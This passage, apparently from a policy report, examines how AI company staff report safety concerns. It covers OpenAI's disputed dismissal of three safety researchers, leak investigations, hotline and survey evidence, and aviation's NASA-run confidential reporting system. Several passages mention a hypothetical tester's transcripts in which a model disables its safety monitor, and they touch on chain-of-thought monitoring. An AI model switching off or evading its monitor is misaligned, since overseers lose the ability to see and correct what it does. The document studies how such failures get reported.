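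This complaint should have been fairly easy to act on because the rule was clear, the main evidence was a set of contracts, and the agency had enforced the same rule many times. If this complaint has produced no visible penalty after more than two years, a tester with three transcripts and an uncertain legal claim shouldn't expect a quick result.

### What prompted the other AI investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. No insider report has been publicly linked to the investigation, although the FTC would have good reason to keep one confidential.

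Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack, which was already public. An employee may have helped his staff privately, but he didn't need an insider to know there was something to investigate. His earlier inquiry into Meta is the clearest example of inside information prompting official action on AI, although that information reached Congress through the press. The inquiry began the day after Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules.

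In March 2024 the European Commission sent information requests to eight services, including Bing, Facebook and TikTok, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. It asked how they were managing AI risks such as invented facts and deepfakes that could mislead voters. The Act already required these companies to assess and reduce such risks, so the Commission had a reason to write to them without a tip, and no known insider report prompted the requests. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from model developers under the AI Act and fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A report through its whistleblower tool could therefore now lead to a penalty.

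The OpenAI complaint is the only one of these four matters that definitely began with insiders writing to an agency, and the only one with no confirmed investigation. This is weak evidence that insider reports don't lead to enforcement, because confidentiality also hides successful reports. The SEC deals with this problem by publishing its awards without naming the whistleblower or the company. California should provide some comparable information from 2027, when SB 53 requires its Attorney General to start publishing anonymised annual figures on employees' reports.

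### Why finance is an imperfect guide

Courts and regulators have had decades to settle what securities law requires companies to tell investors. An accountant who finds invented sales knows that it is illegal to report them to the public as real, and an SEC lawyer knows how to prove it. The tester can't be sure that anything illegal has happened, because the shutdowns themselves break no rule.

Losses are also easier to measure in finance. If a company's share price falls by $5 when it admits to false accounts, and investors hold 100 million shares, they have lost roughly $500 million. Officials can use that figure when they set a penalty, and Call and colleagues used share prices to compare the seriousness of cases. By contrast, nobody has lost anything from the tester's three runs. When a disaster is possible but unlikely, experts may disagree by a factor of a hundred about how bad the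 risk is, so researchers would struggle to tell whether a whistleblower had increased the penalty or had reported a worse danger.

Securities law covers some AI safety claims. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and private companies can't lie to their investors either. If a developer told investors that it had never lost control of a model and the incident log showed otherwise, an employee could report this to the SEC and might get an award. But the false statement has to matter to a reasonable investor. Three shutdowns during a programming task probably wouldn't, unless they forced the company to delay an important product. The SEC could punish only the misleading statement and has no power to order the company to fix the monitor.

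Awards would also work less well under the present AI laws. SB 53's maximum fine falls just short of the SEC's threshold for an award, and even 30% of that fine would give the tester only $300,000, about half a year's pay. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so there might be no money to share. Legislators could instead offer a fixed sum for any report that led officials to order a correction. The sum would need to be large enough to matter to someone with valuable shares, and an award that large may be politically awkward.

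Clearer legal duties for developers would probably help enforcement more than larger awards for whistleblowers. Legislators could copy the rule for carmakers and require a developer to notify a regulator within five working days of learning that a safeguard named in its safety report had failed a test. Officials would need to define "failed" carefully, or companies would report every trivial fault. But with such a rule, a tester's transcripts and dated write-up could prove a violation without a judge having to decide how dangerous the model was.

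## Whether leaks and leak investigations silence staff

Testers' dated write-ups can prove a violation only if testers are still willing to write them. Their willingness may depend on what happened to the last colleague who spoke up, or on what managers did after the last leak. The most detailed case so far is OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026.

### From a news story to three dismissals

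Current AI models write out much of their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and they read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way. By summer 2026 they were worried that new designs would let models reason at length while writing less of it down.

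Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. According to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

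Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he dealt with Greenblatt because METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says they communicated through OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information published its story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically.

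A week later OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Journal first reported them. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, accused them of mishandling information "outside established company procedures". After the first report, Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. At that point OpenAI had not said who the three were or what they had shared.

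The researchers answered on 8 October with an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. OpenAI's research leaders replied on X the next morning (Cerullo, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

### What each side says

The three talked to outsiders about safety, some of them used disappearing messages, and Wang opened a sensitive email addressed to an executive. Nobody disputes this, but there is disagreement over whether they had permission, whether they shared anything confidential, and whether this conduct was the real reason for the dismissals.

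| Researcher | The reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The same |
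| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened the email by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

Korbak says he was given the reason for his dismissal verbally, not in writing. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a "pattern of misconduct" but did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

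Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny giving The Information its story. They write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the article undermined their work on limits that all developers would accept. This is plausible, since a company that has just lost a secret is likely to be more nervous about talks with competitors. It doesn't prove that they weren't the source, because somebody who had given up on those talks might have leaked anyway. Greenblatt also denies being the source. OpenAI's reply of 9 October did not accuse any of them.

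That reply, which ETV Bharat reproduces in full, alleged a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company said it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes but generally kept employment matters private, so it did not describe the breach. The three had mentioned a rumour among staff about someone sharing a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI never raised with them. If this was the additional breach, the company dismissed them without hearing their answer; otherwise, some of their former colleagues may be drawing lessons from a false rumour.

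Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have broken a rule about messaging apps, and OpenAI may have enforced it strictly because it disliked how much he was telling an auditor. The policies for the METR investigation were also still being developed while he worked on it, according to the letter, so an honest employee could have misjudged what they allowed.

Casar and other House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter on 29 October that was partly about the dismissals. According to The Next Web's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, and no answer appears to be public.

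Their letter also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Staff who know both stories could conclude that warning managers achieves nothing and that talking to outsiders is dangerous.

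The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators. That did not happen, although the company limited the embedded assessments it announced in November.

### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling highly capable AI. The company accused him of leaking. He said he had only sent a harmless brainstorming document on safety to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive information.

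Aschenbrenner had also given board members a memo in which he argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He says the company gave him a formal warning for this and later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. thezvi summarises his account in *OpenAI #8* and cautions that it is only one side of the story. OpenAI later told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

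In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed the planned launch of an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica, and that she doubted the company could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

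Unlike the others, her case involved no confidential information. If the discrimination happened, her views on the product are irrelevant to whether the company should have dismissed her. Aschenbrenner's case is closer to that of the three researchers. In both, a safety employee shared something with outside experts, believing he had removed the secrets, but the company disagreed about what was secret.

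Incentives may also explain why OpenAI said less in 2026. thezvi points out that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for, and that this made the company look worse. People can dispute a specific reason, so an employer that mentions only a "breach of trust" gives critics less to attack, but it also leaves the remaining staff with no rule to follow.

The three disputed dismissals show that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to convince people that its stated reasons were the real ones. They do not prove that it has a policy of dismissing critics. Employees who leave quietly after breaking a rule rarely become news, and a developer with thousands of staff will sometimes dismiss people who have also criticised it.

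### Why outsiders can seldom tell

When a safety researcher talks to an outside expert, the conversation can be both a safety warning and a breach of confidentiality. To prove a breach, the company would have to show what the researcher revealed, which might mean publishing the secret. It also has legal and ethical reasons not to discuss former employees, as thezvi acknowledges. If researchers set their messages to disappear, they also lose evidence that they revealed nothing confidential.

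Even a fair leak investigation would affect critics disproportionately, because they are more likely to talk to outside safety groups. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them outspoken about safety. Thirty of those 50 regularly talk to outside groups, and so do 30 of the other 950. After a leak, security staff examine all 60, find that one in ten has broken a rule, and dismiss those six people. If critics break rules at the same rate as the others, three of the six are critics, although critics make up only 5% of the researchers.

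If the rule-breakers are spread evenly, three of the six are outspoken. The company has treated everyone alike, but an outspoken researcher had a 6% chance of losing her job, compared with about 0.3% for anyone else. Her colleagues will notice the difference, and it may frighten them even though nobody intended to punish criticism.

A company that did want to remove its critics could run the same investigation and overlook the three rule-breakers who never complained. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know how the company treated other people who did the same thing. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker if many other employees used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, and stronger if the company dismissed everyone who did what these three did.

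OpenAI probably has some of this information, since its security team questioned other staff too. It could ask a lawyer acceptable to both sides to compare the cases and publish only the conclusion, which would protect the secrets and the other employees' privacy. A court could also compel the company to produce the records, but only if one of the researchers sued, and a case might take years.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), treats the dismissals as evidence that the industry cannot regulate itself. They note that OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord two days earlier, committing the company to work with an independent evaluator or auditor. They are right that the public has to take OpenAI's word about the reasons for the dismissals. That supports having someone independent check those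 reasons, but it isn't evidence that the company lied about them.

### When a leak makes managers close the files

A leak can reduce internal reporting even if the company punishes nobody. If managers respond by restricting who can read safety reports, a tester can still report that a model disabled its monitor, but an engineer who has seen another model do the same may not see her report and so may miss the pattern.

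The best evidence that leaks silence staff comes from Facebook. In October 2021, weeks after Frances Haugen's documents began to appear in the press, The New York Times reported that Facebook was making some internal discussion groups private to limit leaks. These included groups about platform safety and protecting elections. Staff who worked on other subjects had previously been able to read and comment in them.

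In September 2025 The Washington Post reported on documents that current and former employees of Meta, formerly Facebook, had given to Congress. The employees alleged that Meta had changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, within weeks of Haugen's leak. Under the alleged changes, researchers could involve lawyers, which can make a document legally privileged, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Meta replied that the employees had used a few examples to create a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022.

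A company can approve 180 studies and still ask for cautious wording in all of them, so the number of studies does not refute the allegation. If the employees are right, Meta's case fairly directly supports the developers' argument that people write less honestly when they expect leaks. However, Meta chose this response. It could have kept the research open to staff and published more of it, which would have left less to leak.

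There is less evidence from AI developers. Anthropic withholds model architectures from METR, citing a high risk that they would leak, but this decision doesn't seem to have followed any particular leak.

At OpenAI, the pressure to restrict access began before The Information's story, though the September leak may have strengthened the case for secrecy. During the summer, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. A year earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was limiting sensitive projects to selected staff because it feared foreign spies.

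The leak may also have hurt employees who were using internal channels. Balesni had taken his proposal to colleagues, an executive and a board member, as a company would want. After the story appeared, investigators treated his contacts with Greenblatt as suspicious. Whoever spoke to The Information may have wanted to help employees like him, but seems to have made his position much worse.

### When punishment makes staff go quiet

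Staff who fear punishment can still see the problem but decide not to mention it. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were now "afraid of raising safety concerns" and afraid to talk to third parties. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang as saying the message to remaining staff was that "you could be next, without being told why".

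Korbak's evidence is second-hand, and he has an interest in showing that his dismissal did harm. But he is better placed than OpenAI to hear about this kind of fear, because an employee who is afraid to speak is unlikely to tell her managers so.

OpenAI says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. This is compatible with Korbak's claim, which is about what his colleagues now believe. OpenAI could be right about its reasons for dismissing people and still have frightened its safety staff, particularly if they can't find out what those reasons were.

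Some former employees share his worry. Pamela Mishkin, whom thezvi quotes, said that embedded evaluation depends on trust between safety researchers and both executives and evaluators, and that the dismissals would discourage dissent. According to thezvi, current OpenAI staff did not comment at all. They may have been afraid, but lawyers may also have told them to say nothing, or they may not have known what had happened.

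The dismissals did not silence everybody. Mills talked to more than two dozen people about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI for a story published almost eight weeks after the dismissals. David Robinson criticised OpenAI's safety culture under his own name in October, though only after resigning. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a rebellion at their companies, but Axios published it the day after the dismissals, so it is better evidence of the mood before them than of their effect.

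None of this shows that staff still report problems internally. An anonymous source has avoided giving her name to the company, as a frightened employee might. Punishment could therefore reduce internal reports while increasing leaks. If the tester thinks that objecting in a meeting will mark her as a troublemaker, calling a reporter may seem safer.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help even if they were strict. Employees who know they may discuss test results but not model designs can discuss the results with confidence, while those who know only that three colleagues lost their jobs for mishandling "sensitive information" will probably discuss neither. The company should specify which subjects and messaging apps it allows, and staff should be able to get written permission.

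Better evidence that the fear of losing a job silences people comes from outside AI. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied workplace safety complaints to American regulators. They used the fact that states raise unemployment benefits at different times. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly without making workplaces more dangerous. If workers complain more after an increase, fear of dismissal had probably been holding some of them back.

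Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that complaints increased. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between companies that retaliate and companies that don't, since those probably differ in many other ways. But the study measures complaints to regulators, not internal reports. A few hundred dollars a week in benefits would also mean little to a tester who earns $550,000 a year. Protecting her shares or her visa would be a closer equivalent.

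### What surveys could show

A survey could help show whether AI staff are afraid to report problems, but no large one about reporting channels appears to be public. AIWI's claim that many employees distrust their employers' policies is a poor substitute, because AIWI advises potential whistleblowers and is likely to hear from the most worried employees.

Petitions give some idea of how many employees will express a view. According to the letter from the three researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to slow AI development. Wang counted 1,386 signatories in all and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of the staff at frontier developers. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much less risky than accusing a particular manager of leaving a result out of a safety report.

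The 2013 *National Business Ethics Survey*, by the American nonprofit Ethics Resource Center, is a useful model for other surveys. It questioned 6,420 employees across the American workforce. About 41% (roughly 2,600 people) had seen misconduct in the previous year, and 63% of those (about 1,650) had reported it. Of the people who reported it, 21% (about 350) said they had suffered retaliation.

A survey of staff at AI developers could ask almost the same questions about safety concerns. It should also ask where staff took their concerns, whether they got an answer, and whether they would raise concerns again. Somebody other than the employers should run it, since staff who distrust a hotline will also distrust a questionnaire from the same office. Repeating it every six months would show whether answers changed after a leak or a dismissal. With such a survey from September, OpenAI would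 have learned much more about the effect of October's events.

### Why the number of reports misleads

Companies often publish or track how many reports they receive, but this number alone is not enough to tell whether staff are speaking up, because it depends on both how many problems staff notice and how likely they are to report each one.

| Situation | Problems staff notice | Percentage they report | Reports | Problems nobody reports |
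|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company at the start | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| It becomes safer and staff trust it more | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| It becomes more dangerous and staff trust it less | 150 | 20% | 30 | 120 |

The company receives 30 reports in every row. A board that saw only this figure would think nothing had changed, though the third row has four times as many hidden problems as the second. A rise in reports could likewise mean either that staff have become braver or that the models have become worse.

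AI developers could solve part of this problem more easily than most companies, because computers record much of what their models do. An embedded assessor could take 200 test runs in which a safeguard failed before a dismissal and 200 from after it, then check how many in each group led to an internal report within a week. If 120 did before the dismissal and 70 did afterwards, the reporting rate would have fallen from 60% to 35%, even if the total number of failures had also changed. This method would not cover concerns about managers' decisions, which leave less of a record.

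### What hotline records show

Stubben and Welch (2020) had better data than most researchers. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, they analysed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies made through systems run by NAVEX, a large hotline provider, and looked at what happened to the companies over the following years.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Companies one standard deviation higher in their use of the internal reporting system, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly heavy user, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

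This suggests that some companies get more reports than others mostly because their staff are more willing to report. If companies with many reports had more wrongdoing, they should have faced more lawsuits. The finding also gives executives a selfish reason to want complaints, because a manager who hears about a problem early can fix it before somebody sues.

The study doesn't prove that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits, because a well-run company may have both a hotline that people trust and careful managers who avoid trouble in other ways. Most of the reports were also about ordinary matters such as harassment, theft and conflicts of interest, which human resources departments know how to handle. Engineers, by contrast, may disagree for months about whether three shutdowns matter. Still, the result gives an AI developer's board good reason to worry when its safety hotline receives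 no reports.

### Whether outside awards empty the hotline

When the SEC was designing its whistleblower programme, companies objected that employees would skip the internal hotline and go straight to the government for the chance of a large award. If they were right, making it easier for AI staff to report concerns outside the company could leave developers knowing less about their own models.

The available figures don't support this fear. In its annual report for 2017, the SEC said that about 83% of the award winners who had worked for the company concerned had first raised the problem internally, or understood that their supervisor or compliance staff already knew. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 people who had brought lawsuits with potentially large rewards. Of the 22 insiders,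 18 had first tried to fix the problem within the company.

Both figures cover only people who eventually reported outside their company, and neither shows what they would have done without the possibility of an award. Some employees may report internally because the SEC's rules can increase their award for doing so, and others because they hadn't heard of the programme. A convincing study would compare internal reports at similar companies before and after awards became available to only some of their employees.

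NAVEX's yearly figures are also reassuring, but no more conclusive. The typical number of internal reports per employee at its client companies rose in the years after the SEC's award programme began, so the awards clearly didn't cause internal reporting to collapse. However, easier online forms or more misconduct could have caused the increase, and it might have been larger without the awards.

Employees seem to take concerns outside the company mainly after it has disappointed them, so a developer that wants to hear about problems first should focus on responding to the people who report them. OpenAI sets no deadline for resolving safety concerns. If a tester waits four months and then gets an automatic message saying the review is over, she has little reason to use the hotline again, whether or not a regulator is offering her money.

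## How aviation keeps safety reports coming

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States send NASA more than 10,000 safety reports a month. In many of these reports, workers admit mistakes that could have lost them their licences. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October, has called for the AI industry to learn from others. Aviation is a good place to start because it has 50 years of experience with what encourages or discourages reporting.

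### Why the reports go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to tell pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

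The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and at first ran it alone. Most aviation groups opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to an earlier study of near-collisions, whose participants believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they helped to collect. People who reported their own mistakes would also be confessing to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot fine or ground anybody, to receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and was soon receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected.

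NASA's independence was probably not the only reason the reporting scheme succeeded. The FAA also agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft out of the database to win over the aviation groups. But the scheme had failed for a year under the FAA, and it succeeded once NASA received the reports instead.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and climbs to 10,400 feet when she should have stopped at 10,000. Nobody is hurt. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens if she reports it:

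1. She sends a form online or by post. A strip at the top carries her name and contact details.
2. Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with her name still on it.
3. If the report reveals a hazard that someone should deal with soon, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it.
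4. An analyst may telephone her to clarify the details.
5. NASA deletes anything that could identify her or anyone else in the report. It stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her and keeps no copy.
6. If the analysts choose the report for fuller study, a coded version goes into a public database. NASA destroys the original.

The stamped strip helps her if the FAA learns about the climb another way, such as from radar. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. And she must prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

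The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for reports or use them as evidence in enforcement, except when they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The system received 106,087 reports in 2023. The trade publication AIN (2025) put the average for 2025 at about 11,000 a month. In February 2026, the latest month for which NASA gives a breakdown, the system received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

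These totals partly depend on how much people fly. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Airlines can also forward copies of reports from their own programmes, so some of the growth since the 1970s may come from better data links rather than greater trust.

NASA itself has no authority to correct hazards. After an alert in 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather, and to move it closer to the runway edge. The system works well for problems like this, where the recipient of the alert didn't know about the hazard and has no strong reason to leave it uncorrected.

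### Reporting to the airline

The FAA's promise doesn't bind the pilot's employer, which could still discipline her for the climb. Many airlines address this with an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which staff report to the company. A committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the union decides whether a report qualifies. If it does, the reporter gets limited immunity from FAA discipline, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. The airline normally agrees not to punish her either. It can then retrain her or rewrite a confusing procedure, which NASA cannot do.

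The programmes rely on distinguishing honest mistakes from recklessness. GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, recommends a "substitution test", in which a reviewer considers whether someone with comparable training and experience would probably have done the same in the circumstances. If so, blaming the person achieves nothing. An independent reviewer could apply the same test to Tomek Korbak's use of Signal at OpenAI.

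Having two channels also makes changes in the number of reports easier to interpret. In 2025, reports fell in an ASAP for charter operators. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs the program, suggested several explanations, including the season, safer flying and lower participation. AIN thought lower participation was more likely because reports to NASA had stayed high. An AI developer that relies only on its own hotline couldn't make this comparison if its reports fell.

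### When the FAA offered immunity, then tried to withdraw it

In January 1968 the FAA promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near-collision. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explained that the agency thought fear of enforcement was keeping many incidents hidden. The promise was for one year, but the FAA called reporting under it "successful" in a follow-up circular and later continued the same procedures beyond the study.

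The word "successful" doesn't show how much reporting increased, and the FAA changed several things at once. It distributed postage-free forms, asked for a report of every near-collision, and offered to keep names from the public. Any of these could have increased reporting even without immunity. Looking back on the scheme, the FAA later concluded that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether it could preserve their anonymity.

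In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, reopened the argument about immunity by proposing to end it for ASRS reports. Under the original rules, one report protected everybody involved in the incident. Bond complained that an airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and he said immunity had blocked another 116.

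In Eisenbraun's account, John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because FAA staff did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. He traced another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. By his count, immunity accounted for at most a third of the blocked cases. Aviation groups added that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement. They worried about losing some of the other 97%, because a pilot who isn't sure whether she has broken a rule may stay silent to be safe.

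The two sides compromised. Immunity now covers only the person who files a report, and she has to prove that she filed it. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. The system received about 5,000 reports a year before the change and receives more than 100,000 now. Growth in air traffic and easier forms explain some of that increase, but the increase still suggests that reporters can accept limited protection as long as they know exactly where the limits are.

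### Denmark breaks its promise and makes a new one

The clearest evidence that disclosure reduces reporting comes from Denmark. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at the Danish aviation regulator, recounts that in 1997 the freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of safety reports. Airlines were angry, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator extra information. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

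In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that made reports confidential and gave reporters immunity. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), staff have 72 hours to report, and anyone who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence. The law gives no immunity for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

Flight reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 870 of them concerned air traffic control, including many incidents of a type nobody had reported before. The increase lasted, with an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

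But the law also made reporting compulsory, and people who stayed silent could be fined. Fear of fines may therefore explain some of the increase, and nobody can separate its effect from that of confidentiality because both rules began on the same day. Confidentiality probably still mattered, since a fine is a weak threat when only the people involved know that anything happened.

The fall in 1998 is better evidence because it came before the new duty to report, though it covers only one country and compares only two years. Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly at fault but did not punish them, and Moxon, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported that controllers' reports still fell by 50%.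 The prospect of a trial seems to have been enough to deter people from reporting.

The Danish regulator also acted on the reports. It noticed that aircraft were entering runways without permission and ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded cases in private aviation rose to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Christensen presents this as a gradual improvement, which is plausible because total reporting stayed high.

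The Danish case supports AI developers' argument about candour, although the pilots were describing their own errors and the safety tester is describing a model's behaviour.

### The Comair lawsuit

On 27 August 2006, a Comair jet at Lexington, Kentucky, lined up on the wrong runway and crashed during take-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists 49 people killed and one seriously injured. According to a Flight Safety Foundation editorial (2008), lawyers suing the airline asked for its Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports to see whether managers had known about unsafe conditions they could have corrected.

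Comair relied on a federal law that protects safety information volunteered to the FAA. The law and its regulations bar the FAA from releasing it to the public, except to correct a safety problem, support a criminal investigation or comply with a court order. Comair admitted that Congress had never created a specific privilege for ASAP reports, but argued that without one the programme would "wither and die". Claims Journal (2008) reports that the FAA, Southwest Airlines and a national pilots' union also filed briefs against disclosure.

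In *In re Air Crash at Lexington, KY, August 27, 2006*, Judge Forester (2008) ruled that privilege did not protect Comair's safety reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), he reasoned that the law restricts what the FAA can publish, and that giving reports to lawyers under a confidentiality order does not release them to the public. He wrote that if such disclosure endangered safety, the airline should ask the FAA or Congress to change the rules. Comair handed over the reports the next month, according to AIN (2008).

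The programme survived the ruling, as the judge expected, although the head of the pilots' union warned that the ruling could destroy it nationwide. The judge had compared such predictions to cymbals banging together very loudly, according to Insurance Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008). In 2025, charter operators alone filed 2,079 ASAP reports on 1,458 events, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. Congress exempted ASAP reports held by the FAA from freedom of information requests in 2012, but this did not stop courts from ordering airlines to produce them.

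The survival of ASAP shows that a court can examine what managers knew without ending a national reporting system. It doesn't show that publishing the reports would have been harmless, because Forester let a few lawyers read them under seal, a much smaller breach than Denmark's in 1997. AI developers who warn that any outside access will stop their staff from reporting should have to explain why a confidentiality order would not be enough.

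Later in 2008 the ASAP agreement for pilots at American Airlines expired, and several other airlines' programmes lapsed around the same time. The main dispute at American was about company discipline rather than the Comair ruling. The pilots' union said the airline had used the programme against pilots, while the airline thought the union wanted too much protection for them. The two sides agreed to revive the programme in 2009.

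Report counts can't measure the harm from these lapses, because a suspended programme receives no reports even if pilots are willing to file them. During a suspension, pilots could still report to NASA, but the airline lost its most direct source of information about its own flights. This is a good reason for an AI developer's staff to have both an internal and an outside recipient for their reports.

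### Boeing and the law for whistleblowers

A factory inspector who finds a badly fitted part wants her managers to stop and fix the aircraft, but she may be afraid of them. Unlike the pilot who climbed too high, she has made no mistake, so she doesn't need the FAA to forgive her.

Congress covered this kind of report in a separate law, AIR21, passed in 2000. It bars airlines and their contractors from punishing employees who tell the employer or the federal government about suspected violations of air safety rules. Senator Grassley's AI bill uses AIR21's procedure for complaints to the Labor Department.

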